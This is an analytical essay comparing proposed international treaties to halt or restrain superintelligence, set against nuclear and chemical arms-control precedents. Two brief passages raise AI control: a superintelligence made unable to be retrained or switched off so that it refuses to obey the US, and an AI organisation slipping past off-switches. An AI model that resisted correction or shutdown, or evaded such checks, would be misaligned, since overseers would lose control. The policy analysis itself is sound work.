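Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives middle powers very different advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and imagines the United States producing as much as 99% of world GDP. It therefore argues that middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should help the United States compete with China, and demand lasting access to its best AI in return.

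They would start with ordinary commerce. They could host American data centres, invest in AI companies and adopt AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt the companies too. If Washington still denied them access, they would turn to China, and might eventually sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that had been going to the United States. China has an interest in making this option attractive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

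Forethought suggests two further safeguards for a time when the danger is more obvious. Allies could demand a way to disable or destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. They could also insist that American superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush them. That refusal would be reliable only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI. Forethought concedes that Americans might find handing over this much control insane, and that allies would struggle to verify it.

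The first steps are much easier than forming a coalition, because each country can take them alone and benefits immediately. But they would speed up the race. They also use the leverage a coalition would need, since a country that trades its chip supplies for access to AI cannot also withhold them to enforce a halt. And countries that rely on the United States for their defence would find it hard to make a credible threat to turn to China.

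The choice depends mainly on what a government fears. If it worries about American domination, Forethought's bargain makes sense because guaranteed access to AI is valuable. A government that thinks nobody could control superintelligence should prefer a halt, because access would not protect it. Forethought accepts that middle powers might ask for a pause if they saw the United States heading for total dominance, but it thinks Washington might refuse.

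### What would members gain?

MIRI's draft offers access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This would appeal most to countries that cannot afford large data centres. A hospital system in Kenya, for example, could run existing models on supervised chips abroad. The offer would mean less to a country that already had plenty of chips and would have to let inspectors in.

MSADS goes further by sharing the models and technologies its organisation develops. It would also allocate computing power by quotas that give more weight to population and need. If population alone decided the quotas, India would get about 18% of the shared computing power and the United States about 4%. That might appeal to India, but the United States already has far more computing power than anyone else and would have to give up most of its share. Quotas large enough to persuade it to join would look much less fair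 to poorer countries.

The middle-power agreement relies more on trade restrictions, which would make staying out costly. The limits on importing AI services would also hurt members at first, because the best ones come from American and Chinese companies. A government would have to explain to voters and businesses why they were losing useful tools long before the benefits of a halt became visible.

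These barriers would become more powerful as the coalition grew. At the coalition's minimum size, outsiders would face restrictions in a fifth of the world economy. If every country in the table except the United States and China joined, that share would be 34%, and if China then joined, it would be about half. Either superpower might join to isolate the other, and the plan's proponents hope that the fear of being left out would eventually bring in both. But a superpower that joined for this reason would have a strong motive to keep a secret project going, so the coalition would need good inspections before admitting one.

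### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about incidents, but not to limit its development. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical White House announcement, which uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump's administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the term does not mean that the dialogue is about systems far beyond human ability.

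Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither the U.S. nor China explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel might keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not help either country find a secret project, because it carries only what a government chooses to report.

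On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared tests could be an early step towards a red line that both governments knew how to measure. But the tests could also help each side improve its models, so both might be reluctant to share their best tests.

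Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026) and talked about superintelligence without settling on a definition. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

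The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders were on warm terms but their countries still disagreed over chips, and that another meeting was expected in Miami in December. Export controls make an agreement harder because China can see them as an attempt to win the AI race. But the United States could also offer to relax them in return for inspections.

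The two governments have come closest to agreement on keeping AI away from criminals and terrorists. In September, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account that Stan (2026) describes in *'Always under human control'*. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that both could cooperate on extreme risks out of self-interest. Talks about misuse could build the habits and contacts that a larger agreement would need, but such talks do not require either country to stop building more powerful AI.

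### Companies and domestic rules

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Companies can drop these commitments, so the accord alone would not let the American government promise China anything on the companies' behalf.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants legal requirements, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

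A government that could block a training run would already have one of the main powers it needed to enforce a treaty at home. But domestic rules may not last without an international agreement. If China is six months behind, two 90-day waiting periods would use up the American lead unless Chinese companies also waited. Supporters of Amodei's plan therefore have a reason to want a deal with China, and opponents can use the same figures to argue against acting first.

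### The interests behind the proposals

MIRI's researchers think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, which explains why their draft accepts such large economic costs. In an earlier version for general readers, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), they admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. ControlAI, one of the groups behind the middle-power agreement, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. RAND does much of its work for the American government, and its alternatives to MAIM are mostly about what that government should do.

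Some of the other designers have a financial stake in AI. Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM, now runs AI development at Meta, and Eric Schmidt invests in technology companies. MAIM would let companies and governments keep developing AI as long as nobody tried to dominate, which suits people in their position better than MIRI's halt. Their stake is a reason to look closely at what they would count as an attempt to dominate, though it does not make their argument wrong.

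Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI know better than outsiders what their systems can do and which safeguards are practical. They also benefit if rules slow their competitors or cost small companies more than large ones. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The plan would impose costs on Anthropic too, so the accusation is not proof of bad faith. Still, governments would be unwise to let laboratories set the limits without independent advice.

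The officials in charge of the talks are also negotiating other issues. Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States while negotiating with China over tariffs and farm exports. This lets him offer trade concessions in return for AI safeguards, but he could equally give up safeguards to get a better trade deal.

None of the four proposals comes from a Chinese or Indian institution, although MIRI's would need China's agreement and the middle-power plan would probably need India's. A Chinese official who read MIRI's draft might reasonably see it as an American plan to inspect Chinese data centres. The 2024 statement on AI red lines, which Chinese and Western scientists issued jointly, is a better model. If scientists from both sides drafted a proposal together, each government could ask experts it trusted what the rules would require.

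## Who would decide that a rule had been broken, and could members leave?

Before joining a regime, a government will want to know who could accuse it, who could punish it and whether it could leave. It will also want to be sure that a guilty rival can't escape punishment, and these wishes conflict. If a few members can trigger a shutdown or an attack, they may do it by mistake or to hurt a competitor, but if nearly all members have to agree, a few allies can protect a violator.

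The four proposals differ in who makes decisions and how. MIRI's draft leaves most decisions to a council on which the United States and China must agree. MSADS would let about 30% of members switch off a country's computing facilities. The middle-power agreement relies on fixed penalties that all members apply at once, and MAIM relies on each state's own judgement.

### Who could act, and who could block?

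Suppose that 40 states take part. They include the United States and China, except under the middle-power agreement, which would begin without either.

| Rule | Who can start action | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: inspections and findings of violation | The United States and China together | Either of them |
| MIRI's draft: Protective Actions | Any one member with credible evidence | Nobody beforehand |
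| MSADS: off-switches at 30% | Any 12 members | 29 members, by refusing to take part |
| Middle-power agreement: fixed penalties | All 40, after a finding that someone crossed a line | Nobody, after that finding |
| MAIM | Any one state with the means | Nobody |

The 30% rule is a less sensible middle course than it looks, because allies tend to vote together. Suppose the United States and its allies have 15 of the 40 votes, China and its allies have 11, and the other 14 states belong to neither group. The American bloc would have three more than the 12 votes needed to switch off China's data centres, whether or not China had done anything wrong. China's bloc would need only one more vote to do the same to the United States.

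A good threshold is high enough that no bloc can act alone, and low enough that no bloc can shield one of its own members. If the largest bloc has b of the n members, the number of votes required, k, has to satisfy

b < k ≤ n − b

In this example k has to be between 16 and 25, so 12 is too low. The proponent of MSADS accepts that the threshold might have to be higher, possibly above half. A threshold of 21 votes would pass both tests, but no threshold would if one bloc had 20 or more members.

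MSADS's penalties are also mismatched. The organisation's own penalties would require broader agreement as they became more severe, but a group of 12 that had failed to win a vote on reducing a country's computing power might still be able to switch all of it off.

If penalties are automatic, members don't have to argue about the punishment, but they can still argue about the facts. If a lab says that its employees choose the experiments and an informant says that AI does, someone has to decide whom to believe. The middle-power plan's proponents suggest adding verification rules such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. Those articles don't include the draft's council, challenge inspections or dispute procedure, which are in Articles III, X and XI, so the coalition would need its own body to judge evidence, and that body would need a voting rule. Members might also hesitate to find that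 a superpower had broken a rule if the finding committed them all to an embargo.

Under MAIM, there is no institution that states have to persuade, so if China fears an American project, nobody has the authority to rule that its fears are unfounded.

### An inspection that the suspect can veto

Any member of MIRI's proposed coalition could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States and China are the most likely suspects, and each could block any inspection of its own territory or an ally's. The other 38 members in the example would have no vote, though the council could invite some of them to its discussions.

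No voting threshold can fix this in a council of two. If an inspection needs two votes, the suspect can block it, and if it needs one, either member can order it alone. A council of three could decide by majority. The draft allows the council to expand but would still require consensus, so each new member would add another veto.

Article IX of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default. Any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If all 40 states in the example sat on such a council, 30 of the other 38 would have to vote against an inspection to stop it, so any nine could let it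 go ahead by abstaining.

The convention deals with abuse mainly after the inspection. The council reviews whether the accuser misused its right to request one, and considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. During the inspection, the accused state can protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. These rules have had little testing, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. They make an inspection hard to veto, but a powerful state could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

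Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the convention's but did not adopt its approval rule. They want the council's powers to reflect that no AI agreement can work without both superpowers, and either might refuse to join if the other could send inspectors into its military sites at will. But the draft already has another protection against harassment, a limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If the United States and China could inspect each other without permission, an abusive rival could demand a visit only every 18 days or so on average. That seems an acceptable burden in return for removing the veto.

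The draft would also have to stop an accused state from blocking an inspection by rejecting one inspector after another, since both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors, but these would solve the problem only if states could not remove names after an inspection was requested.

### What would happen after a veto?

MIRI's alternative would let each superpower judge for itself, using its own intelligence and the treaty staff's findings. If China vetoed an inspection but the United States still believed it had credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, Article XII would let the United States take a Protective Action without the council's approval.

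In a dispute between the superpowers, then, the draft falls back on MAIM's rule. It should still work better than MAIM, because each government would have chip registers and inspectors' reports from the other's declared sites, not only spies. But a veto could block an inspection, which is the safest way to settle a doubt, and leave the most dangerous way open. A veto would also be hard to interpret, since a government might use it to hide a forbidden project or to protect ordinary military secrets.

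The council's review of Protective Actions would not restrain the superpowers much either. The council would need consensus to find that an attack was unjustified, so the United States could veto a finding against its own attack. Smaller members would have the same legal right as the United States and China to take a Protective Action. But Brazil, for example, would not get the unfiltered information that the superpowers get, and it lacks the forces to attack either of them.

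### How long would a decision take?

Under the draft, a member that suspects another of breaking the rules first notifies it. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection, and once the council calls for one, the accused has 24 hours to open the site:

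1.5 days + 5 days + 1 day = 7.5 days, plus however long the council takes

If the five days run from the original complaint, the total is six days plus however long the council takes. The draft sets no deadline for the council, which can ask its technical staff for more documents and hold closed meetings.

A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, by the earlier breakout calculation. The fixed steps alone could take seven and a half of those days, during which the site could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, 26 times the draft's limit for a training run. If the council then took two weeks to decide, other states would have about a week left to respond.

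The harm from a slow procedure depends on the kind of violation. If a government openly expelled inspectors, nobody would need to ask it for an explanation. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a delay of a week or two would do little harm. Delay would be most dangerous at a large declared site where the evidence was unclear, for example if several sensors failed at once and the operator blamed a power fault.

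The draft appears to let a member request an inspection without first asking for an explanation, which would save time. If the council then had only 12 hours to object, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could enter the site within 36 hours of the request. The draft is already faster than the convention in other respects. It allows five days for an explanation instead of ten, and the convention's verification annex lets a state keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

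Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before they attack. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A frightened government would have more reason to wait if it knew when the ruling would come, so giving the council a deadline would probably improve stability more than shortening the other steps by a day.

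The consensus rule could also slow changes to the limits. The Director-General, who heads the technical staff, could change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research at once if waiting would create a security risk. After 30 days, the change would lapse unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues value consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to loosen them. But the rule would let either superpower block a tighter limit, and a fixed limit gets weaker each year as algorithms improve.

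### Could the regime itself seize power?

MSADS raises this fear most directly, because its organisation would control most of the world's frontier chips and run the most advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues note that plans for an international AI monopoly face some of the obstacles that plans for international control of atomic energy have long faced. One obstacle was voting. In 1946 the United States proposed an atomic authority whose punishments no country could veto. The Soviet Union expected its opponents to outvote it, and refused.

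The plan would copy the European Coal and Steel Community. Its executive, the High Authority, had nine members, who were supposed to act independently of their governments. They could set rules for coal and steel companies and fine those that disobeyed, without asking all six member states each time. A Council of Ministers from the national governments had to approve some of the most important decisions, and an assembly could dismiss the High Authority by a two-thirds vote.

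Those checks constrained the High Authority in practice. In 1959, when Europe had too much coal, it wanted to declare a "manifest crisis" so that it could limit production, but the ministers refused. The member states kept control, but the High Authority could not use its emergency powers in what it considered an emergency.

The AI organisation would have a similarly strong executive at first. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. National authorities would watch the organisation's work, and a large enough minority of members could impose a pause in AI development against its wishes. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. As the situation stabilised, countries would regain control of more of the computing power, and the organisation would mostly monitor its use.

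The comparison is weakest on physical control. The High Authority regulated mines and steelworks that other people owned, and it relied on national governments to collect its fines. The AI organisation would hold the chips itself. If its leaders ignored a vote to dismiss them, or the country hosting the chips took over the site, members would need some way to enforce their decision, so MSADS gives states their own off-switches and keeps missile strikes as a last resort. Both should make a takeover harder, especially with the chips in a few remote places. But an organisation with far better AI than any of its members might find a way around the switches before anyone realised what it intended.

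The proponent does not claim to have removed this danger, but argues that an unchecked race would concentrate power in worse hands. That may be true, but the organisation's executive would be most independent in its first years, before anyone had tested the checks on it.

The technical staff under MIRI's treaty would have much less power, because owners would keep their chips, the staff would monitor AI rather than build it, and either superpower could veto the staff's decisions. The greater risk is that the United States and China would use the treaty to control everyone else. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, wherever it took place, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either country could delay an Indian medical model to help its own companies, unless the Director-General had granted an exemption that both superpowers accepted. The council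 could also amend the treaty without the other members' consent. Those members could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote down an amendment.

Governments could also abuse the treaty at home, for example by using the monitoring of researchers to harass critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present race carries a larger one, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it in the hands of one to ten people. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, making their use transparent and placing them under multilateral control. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but less so if it is far off, because people would then live under the monitoring for years before it prevented anything.

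### Leaving the agreement

MIRI's draft has no end date. A member could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, a common formula in arms treaties that lets each state judge for itself. It would have to give 12 months' notice, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. During that year it would have to move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to sites under council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would face the export controls that MIRI wants for all outsiders, and other states could still take Protective Actions against it if it worked towards superintelligence.

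A state would have little reason to leave unless it wanted to build superintelligence, and then it would have no reason to hand over its chips. The clause requiring it to do so is still useful, because a government that gave notice and then kept its chips would reveal its intentions. But the draft doesn't say when in the 12 months the chips must be handed over, so a state could have time for the 29-day breakout before it had to comply. It would be safer to make the state switch off its large clusters, with inspectors watching, on the day it gave notice.

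The withdrawal terms would bind small countries much more tightly than superpowers. If the United States left, it would be required to surrender the world's largest stock of AI chips, but other countries probably couldn't force it to without a war. The draft also doesn't suspend a departing member's veto on the council during the notice period, so the United States could stop the council from approving anywhere to send the chips. One of the draft's designers has admitted having little confidence in the specific terms and expects governments to negotiate them at length.

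Scher and colleagues want barriers to leaving because one departure could lead to others, and because sanctions may fail, as they did with North Korea. The optional off-switches, chip licences and foreign hosting described earlier would be stronger barriers. If the United States and China held off-switches for each other's clusters, neither could leave and keep its AI industry without the other's consent. Chip licences would spread this power among several countries, but those countries would need their own voting rule, which would have the same problem of blocs.

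A third country that hosted the chips would need the trust of both superpowers and the strength to resist pressure from whichever one wanted its chips back, and few countries have both. Forethought mentions the related idea of putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. That would avoid the need for a host, but only the few countries with anti-satellite weapons could enforce it.

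Barriers to leaving also give governments a reason not to join. Leicht objects that the middle-power plan has "no off-ramps" and offers great rewards for defection. Both faults are hard to fix at once, because letting members leave easily would make joining less risky but would also help Washington lure them away. One compromise would be to let states withdraw freely until the coalition was large enough for its rules to take effect, and to apply strict terms after that.

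A fixed term could also reassure hesitant governments. The treaty that created the Coal and Steel Community lasted 50 years and expired in 2002. But if an AI treaty had a known expiry date, members might spend its last years preparing to race. MIRI instead proposes ending the halt when conditions are safe enough, for example when researchers have spent years solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions. The council would presumably have to agree that conditions were safe enough, so either superpower could prolong the halt. A superpower that expected to lose a new race would have good reason to do so.

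## How does it compare with existing arms control and nonproliferation institutions?

A treaty on superintelligence could draw on eighty years of experience with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The table compares the main institutions on the five things a deterrence regime has to provide.

| | Line | Detection | Response | Who decides | Reasons to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946, never adopted) | Dangerous atomic work by anyone except an international authority | Ownership, surveys and inspection by the authority | Swift, fixed penalties | The UN, with no veto | An end to the American monopoly, access to atomic power |
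| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) and IAEA (1957) | Nuclear weapons in any country but five | Inspectors, mostly at declared sites | Referral to the Security Council | The IAEA's board, then the Council | Restraint by neighbours, civilian nuclear technology |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties (1972–2010) | Numbers and types of missiles, warheads and defences | Satellites, exchanges of data, later inspectors | Withdrawal and a new arms race | Each side for itself | The same limits on the rival |
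| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Inspectors at military sites and private factories | Loss of rights, referral to the Security Council | Members, by vote | Disarmament by rivals, trade in chemicals |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | None of its own | Complaint to the Security Council | The Council | Renunciation by rivals |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1970s) | Sales of listed items without safeguards | Export licences, shared information | Refusal to sell | Each government | Fewer nuclear states, no undercutting by other sellers |

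Detection has improved a great deal since 1946, but responses to violations have not. Of the institutions in the table, every one that took effect leaves serious punishment to the Security Council or to individual governments.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan would have done for atomic energy roughly what MSADS proposes for AI. American officials and scientists wrote it in about five months, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). In January 1946 the secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted a detailed scheme by March. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, altered the scheme and presented it on 14 June.

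Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the supply of uranium, and licensed the rest. This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because only the authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, and inspectors who found someone else running one would not have needed to establish its purpose. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called such a plant "an unambiguous danger signal". The authority would also have had the sole right to study atomic explosives, so that it knew at least as much as any cheat. The inspectors in MIRI's draft would lack that advantage, because they would not do frontier AI research.

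According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee's version relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties for specific offences, such as seizing one of the authority's plants, and insisted that no country could veto them. He wanted a fast response because he thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A country that seized a large AI data centre might need only about one month. Baruch also wanted to spread the plants around the world, which would have limited what any one country could seize. MSADS would gather its chips in a few places, so a host country that seized them would gain much more.

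The Soviet Union answered within days by proposing that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so each government asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union later offered to let the ban and the controls begin together, according to an account from the National Library of New Zealand, but still rejected the majority's plan.

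On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the vote achieved nothing. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to superintelligence, concludes that partial, targeted controls may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

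Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch's plan would have failed for several reasons besides his attack on the veto, which delegates privately criticised as "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The American government had lost whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The failure shows that a large majority achieves little without the main rival, and that the order of the steps can be as hard to settle as the final arrangement, though one failed negotiation cannot show that international ownership never works. MIRI's draft would make the order easier to settle by having the United States and China accept limits and inspections at the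 same time.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of a speech by President Eisenhower in December 1953. Eight countries, later twelve, drafted its statute, which governments approved in 1956. The agency began work the next year to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody turned it into weapons. In 1958, Ireland began campaigning for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in about three years of talks that ended in 1968.

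The NPT is an unequal bargain. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. The other countries that joined gave up the right to build any. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the accounts and use seals and cameras to watch for diversion. Until the 1990s the agency looked mainly at what countries had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can decline it. The Iraqi case shows that an AI regime would need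 to search for undeclared chips as well as keep a register of declared ones.

If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-country board can refer it to the Security Council by majority vote, even if that country objects. This is an advantage over the two-member council in MIRI's draft. But the agency's own penalties are limited to withdrawing help and privileges, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, can veto action there.

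North Korea exposed the weakness of this arrangement. It joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and the next year it refused them access to two suspect sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea again announced that it was leaving, and claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty for the departure. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

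Inspectors did their job in North Korea's case, raising the alarm 14 years before its first nuclear test. After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, other governments had more than three years to act before the test. They were reluctant because its artillery could hit Seoul and China did not want the North Korean government to collapse. If an AI regime detected a breakout equally well, governments would have far less time to overcome similar reluctance.

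The NPT has still done better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, and IAEA inspectors then checked its records. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because American security guarantees also persuaded countries such as Japan and West Germany not to build nuclear weapons.

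Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it, and in 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the four-week meeting in New York ended on 22 May without a vote. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the final draft had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

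Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since one such dispute also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. But Viet said that more than one part of the text was in trouble, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found in November that members were still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The conference's failure did not change anyone's legal duties, and inspectors kept working in most countries. An AI treaty should therefore keep its daily monitoring separate from its political meetings, so that a dispute at a conference does not interrupt monitoring.

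### American and Soviet treaties

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had the narrower purpose of reducing the temptation for either side to strike first, while both kept enough weapons to destroy each other. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say this era of arms control began after the Soviet Union had largely caught up, when the search for new advantages was making deterrence unstable. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States will be more willing to accept limits once it has lost its lead.

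The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between November 1969 and May 1972. It limited each side to two missile defence sites, and later to one. For three decades, two hostile powers accepted the kind of agreed vulnerability that MAIM needs. But the treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002 because it wanted better defences.

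The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 took six years to negotiate, including more than a year when talks stopped. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it and let inspectors watch. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

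A treaty can limit AI development without measuring the harm a model will do. INF inspectors checked whether a missile was an SS-20, not what the Soviet Union meant to do with it, and limits on chips and training work in the same way. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, because nobody can measure a model and prove to every expert's satisfaction what harm it will do. They are right about models, but sensors that distinguish training from ordinary use could become a rough equivalent. The measured quantity is a less reliable guide to danger for AI than for missiles, however, because a training run of a fixed size produces a more capable model every year.

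The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 took nine years to negotiate. New START, which followed in 2010, took American and Russian officials about a year. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers in total, so that neither could hold a large reserve and suddenly deploy it. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for chips in storage.

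New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Russia had stopped exchanging data in 2023, in protest at American support for Ukraine. The expiry was an unplanned test of whether limits can survive as shared expectations alone. In February, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that his country would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia had offered to do this for a year, but the United States had not formally answered.

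Either side could easily make or break such an understanding. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry. Crews could arm American bombers within days or weeks, though fully loading the missiles would take much longer. Satellites would reveal some of this loading. American officials had no inspectors in Russia in 2024, but they judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. The simplest version of MAIM would also depend on unwritten rules and spying, but chips are much harder to see than bombers.

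China has never accepted a limit on its strategic nuclear weapons, as NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, points out. It has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. But Xi did not repeat the demand for cuts, which may be a small opening.

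China is much closer to the United States in AI than in warheads, so it has less reason to insist that the leader cut first, although it could still object to a freeze that left the United States with more chips. Russia and China also now link arms control to other disputes. China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. If either country could suspend AI inspections for a similar reason, the other might have to treat an ordinary diplomatic dispute as the start of a breakout.

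### Chemical weapons

Negotiators at a UN-backed disarmament conference in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992. It took effect in 1997, and 193 states have joined. Inspectors from its implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watched members destroy every declared stockpile. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for regulating private companies. Many chemicals used in pesticides, plastics and inks can also help make weapons, so the convention sorts them into lists with different rules and sends inspectors to ordinary factories. Chemical companies helped design these inspections and took part in trials, which made it easier to protect their trade secrets. The convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including ones nobody has invented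 yet, so chemists cannot avoid the ban by altering a molecule.

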